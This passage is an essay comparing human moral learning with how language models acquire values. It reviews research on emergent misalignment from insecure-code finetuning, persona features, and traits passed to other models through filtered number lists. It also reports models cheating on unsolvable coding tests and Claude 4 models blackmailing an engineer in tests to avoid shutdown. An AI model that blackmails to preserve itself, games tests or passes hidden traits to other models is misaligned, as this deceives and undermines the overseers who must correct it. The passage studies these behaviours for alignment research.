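People with a strong commitment treat such examples differently. John Woolman's neighbors had been buying slaves for decades, and he concluded that they were breaking the golden rule, not that the rule allowed slavery. A model with a conviction like his would have treated the 164 examples as the clerk's mistakes. Developers would like that, because large training sets are bound to contain some bad examples. But they also need to correct models that have learned the wrong principle, which would be much harder if a model dismissed their corrections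 as mistakes.

Values learned from documents can also fade even when later training includes no examples against them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used documents to teach models concern for animals, but these models' advantage over others disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. The Occidental College students who ate less meat after one talk relapsed similarly, but over most of a year.

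Models can also overgeneralize from examples. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June, describes training Gemini 3 Flash with both documents and example conversations. One early set of examples was meant to teach the model when to act on its own initiative. In each example, a user asked something unclear and the model sensibly asked what they meant. The resulting model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

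After the team had fixed such problems, it tested the model in four situations unlike its training. In one, the model played a therapist, and another AI played a client who wanted it to confirm his delusions. In another, an AI auditor pressed it over five turns to abandon a particular trait. Training on example conversations improved the model's behavior on all four tests, and training on documents improved it on most of them. Versions trained only on documents could list the traits long before they reliably showed them. The team spent many weeks on documents that did not work, so a laboratory that tries this method and sees no effect may just have written poor documents.

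Developers can also train a model to apply whatever principles it is given, instead of teaching it a particular set. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) trains models to check their answers against the principles supplied at the time. On principles absent from training, the trained models gave the better answer in 82% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model, against models that simply had the principles in their instructions. They also improved on medical and financial principles. This training is closer to a rabbi's education in applying religious law than to a convert's adoption of new values, and it leaves open how the models would behave when given no principles.

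*Self-CTRL* (June 2026) instead rewards a model when its behavior agrees with the principles it states. Consistency also improved on kinds of request that the researchers had kept out of training. The ethics professors who condemned eating meat and still ate it could have become consistent either by giving up meat or by deciding that there was nothing wrong with it. A model can likewise change either its behavior or its stated principles, so consistency is worth having only if the principles are good.

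### How insecure code leads to bad advice

Training a model to do one bad thing can, surprisingly, make it behave badly in unrelated ways. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, January 2026; effect first reported in February 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected, but it also said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested illegal schemes to people who had asked harmless questions. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

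The model usually still refused harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. Models trained specifically to grant such requests did not show the same broad change. The insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change either, because when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security, the model learned to write it without becoming generally malicious. The change seems to depend on what the examples suggest about the assistant. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a stranger's program is careless or means harm, but supplying the same flaws for a lesson is only doing as asked.

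The effect suggests that training works through broad concepts that a model already has. The text used in pretraining describes many kinds of people, including saboteurs and crooked advisers. Fine-tuning could teach the model thousands of separate facts about where to put security flaws, or it could make the model more like a character from that text who would write such code and also give bad advice about money and marriage. According to the review of earlier work in *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), models trained on different kinds of bad examples change internally in nearly the same direction. One research group argues that models learn the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one.

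Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked in July for such a character inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model process the same text twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. The words were identical, so any difference in the model's internal activity had to reflect who it took the speaker to be. The difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. He then did two things with it:

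1. He removed this pattern of activity while the model was learning from bad examples. Broad misbehavior, which otherwise appeared in 27.7% of answers, disappeared. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference.
2. He added the pattern to a model that had seen no bad examples. It misbehaved in up to 45.4% of answers.

This is good evidence that the pattern existed before the bad training and that the bad training used it. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the method may block more than a bad character. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the result about code for a class. Models trained on the harmless version misbehaved at least as often as those trained on the insecure code.

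Nadaf's model had already had chat training, so his experiment can't show where the character came from. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been through pretraining, which suggests that ordinary text contains enough material for a model to learn such a character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reported in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026) that bad training strengthens internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. But fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misbehavior, while fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material did. A model may treat a document as information about the world and an answer as an example of how it should behave.

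Researchers have not settled why the change spreads so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) says that rival explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against each other. It also describes evidence that models go wrong in different ways. Those trained on insecure code tend to seek control and invade people's privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. This is evidence against the idea that training switches a single concept of evil on or off. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports an objection to the whole line of research, which is that developers rarely train a model on only one narrow kind of example, and mixing in ordinary data would be more realistic.

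Training can spread good behavior in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reward training with difficult conversations, which graders scored for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The model then did better than one with the usual training on 44 of 53 tests. Another model had such conversations only about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding problems that could not be solved honestly, the health-trained model avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the model with the usual training. When graders instead rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations, the model did not improve significantly, so the effect came from what the graders rewarded, not the subject matter.

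None of this required training the model on a document of principles first. That fits poorly with the simple prediction that principles generalize further than examples, but it makes sense if the model already has the concept of honesty from pretraining. Examples can then elicit that concept, provided they don't fit another one equally well. The 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first attempt may have been too ambiguous, because an assistant that declines to blackmail someone could be decent, timid or uninterested. If the assistant also explains why it declines, fewer interpretations remain. Reasons may therefore work mainly by narrowing down which of the model's concepts the examples illustrate.

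Emergent misalignment supports part of Wheaton's argument, namely that fine-tuning can easily direct a model towards a concept it already has, since six thousand examples were enough. But nobody intended that concept, and a model trained on web text has learned as much about villains as about honest advisers. Training that changes a broad concept affects everything the concept applies to, whether the change is good or bad. A developer who rewards honest medical advice may get honest code as well, but one who accidentally rewards a few hidden shortcuts may get a model with a concept of itself as a cheat.

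Better understanding may make the harm spread further. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is more capable than GPT-4o. People seem to keep their faults more separate. Some ethics professors ate meat even though they thought it was wrong, but none of them is known to have then adopted extreme views on unrelated subjects, such as admiration for dictators.

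### Where models differ from people

The human cases are useful evidence about models only where the two resemble each other in ways that matter. Five differences seem especially important.

Language models fit the pattern of understanding a norm before adopting it better than most people do. Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on a great deal of text about blackmail before anyone trained it to refuse to blackmail people. By contrast, a child in an observant Jewish family learns not to touch the light switch on the Sabbath years before she hears about the Tabernacle, from which the rule is derived. Adults who understood an ideal before adopting it, such as the vegetarians persuaded by an argument and the students who chose a vocation, are therefore better evidence about models than the children who learned the made-up game of daxing. But even the vegetarians had an easier start than models, which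 have already been trained on many stories about AIs that only pretend to be obedient, because a student who reads Rachels has not read thousands of stories about people like her who only pretend to be vegetarian.

On Byrnes's account, an inborn reward for other people's approval turns ideas into motives. A model has only the reward its developers give it, which depends on what their graders can measure. The two young adults with brain injuries from infancy are therefore weaker evidence about models, because they may have been unable to learn from reward and punishment, whereas models learn from reward very readily. The seminary students who were late are stronger evidence. They had learned to help strangers but were under pressure to do something else, and a coding model rewarded for passing tests is in much the same position.

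A language model has no body and has never depended on anyone to look after it. People's aversion to sex with siblings depends on growing up in the same household, so it is almost useless as a guide to how models acquire values. The taught prohibition on incest is still relevant because it can be learned without a shared household. The abolition of slavery is also a weaker guide, because many Quakers were persuaded by imagining themselves as captives, and a model has no family to lose.

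However, some motives that seem to need a body can come from text. The Claude 4 models had no life to protect, but in tests they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. If so, they learned their apparent fear of shutdown from people, as they learned about honesty, rather than having a drive to survive. Training them on stories about calmer AIs could then partly replace that fear.

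A person's family, friends and colleagues correct them for decades, and often disagree with one another. A model gets far more corrections in a much shorter time, mostly from graders that follow the same instructions. Jewish law and the Quakers are therefore weaker guides to how models acquire values, because both relied on slow argument between people who did not share all the same mistakes. The difference also weakens the comparison with people who injured a particular part of the brain only in adulthood. Their normal upbringing seems to have had lasting effects, whereas a model's concern for animals, learned from documents, was lost after further training on 5,000 unrelated samples.

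Rewarded behavior may last longer. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice, one already rewarded for good traits and one with no reward training yet. On a test of general misbehavior, the first lost 8 points out of 100 and the second lost 36. Part of that difference could be due to reward training of any kind, so it is only weak evidence that good traits resist later training.

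Each Quaker had a separate upbringing, and a few came to oppose slavery while the rest still accepted it. Thousands of copies of one model have no such minority to object as Woolman did, unless developers deliberately train some models differently. This makes abolition a weaker guide to how a model's mistakes might be discovered. Copies can also pass on faults that nobody can see. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in April, describes a version of GPT-4.1 that became malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers had it write lists of numbers and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on these lists could still become malicious.

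The medieval Church's marriage rules are a better guide here. The Church taught the same mistaken idea of kinship across much of Europe, but when it narrowed its ban on marriage between relatives, the rule changed for everyone at once. Developers can likewise replace a faulty model everywhere at once, if they notice the fault before they use the model's writing to train the next one.
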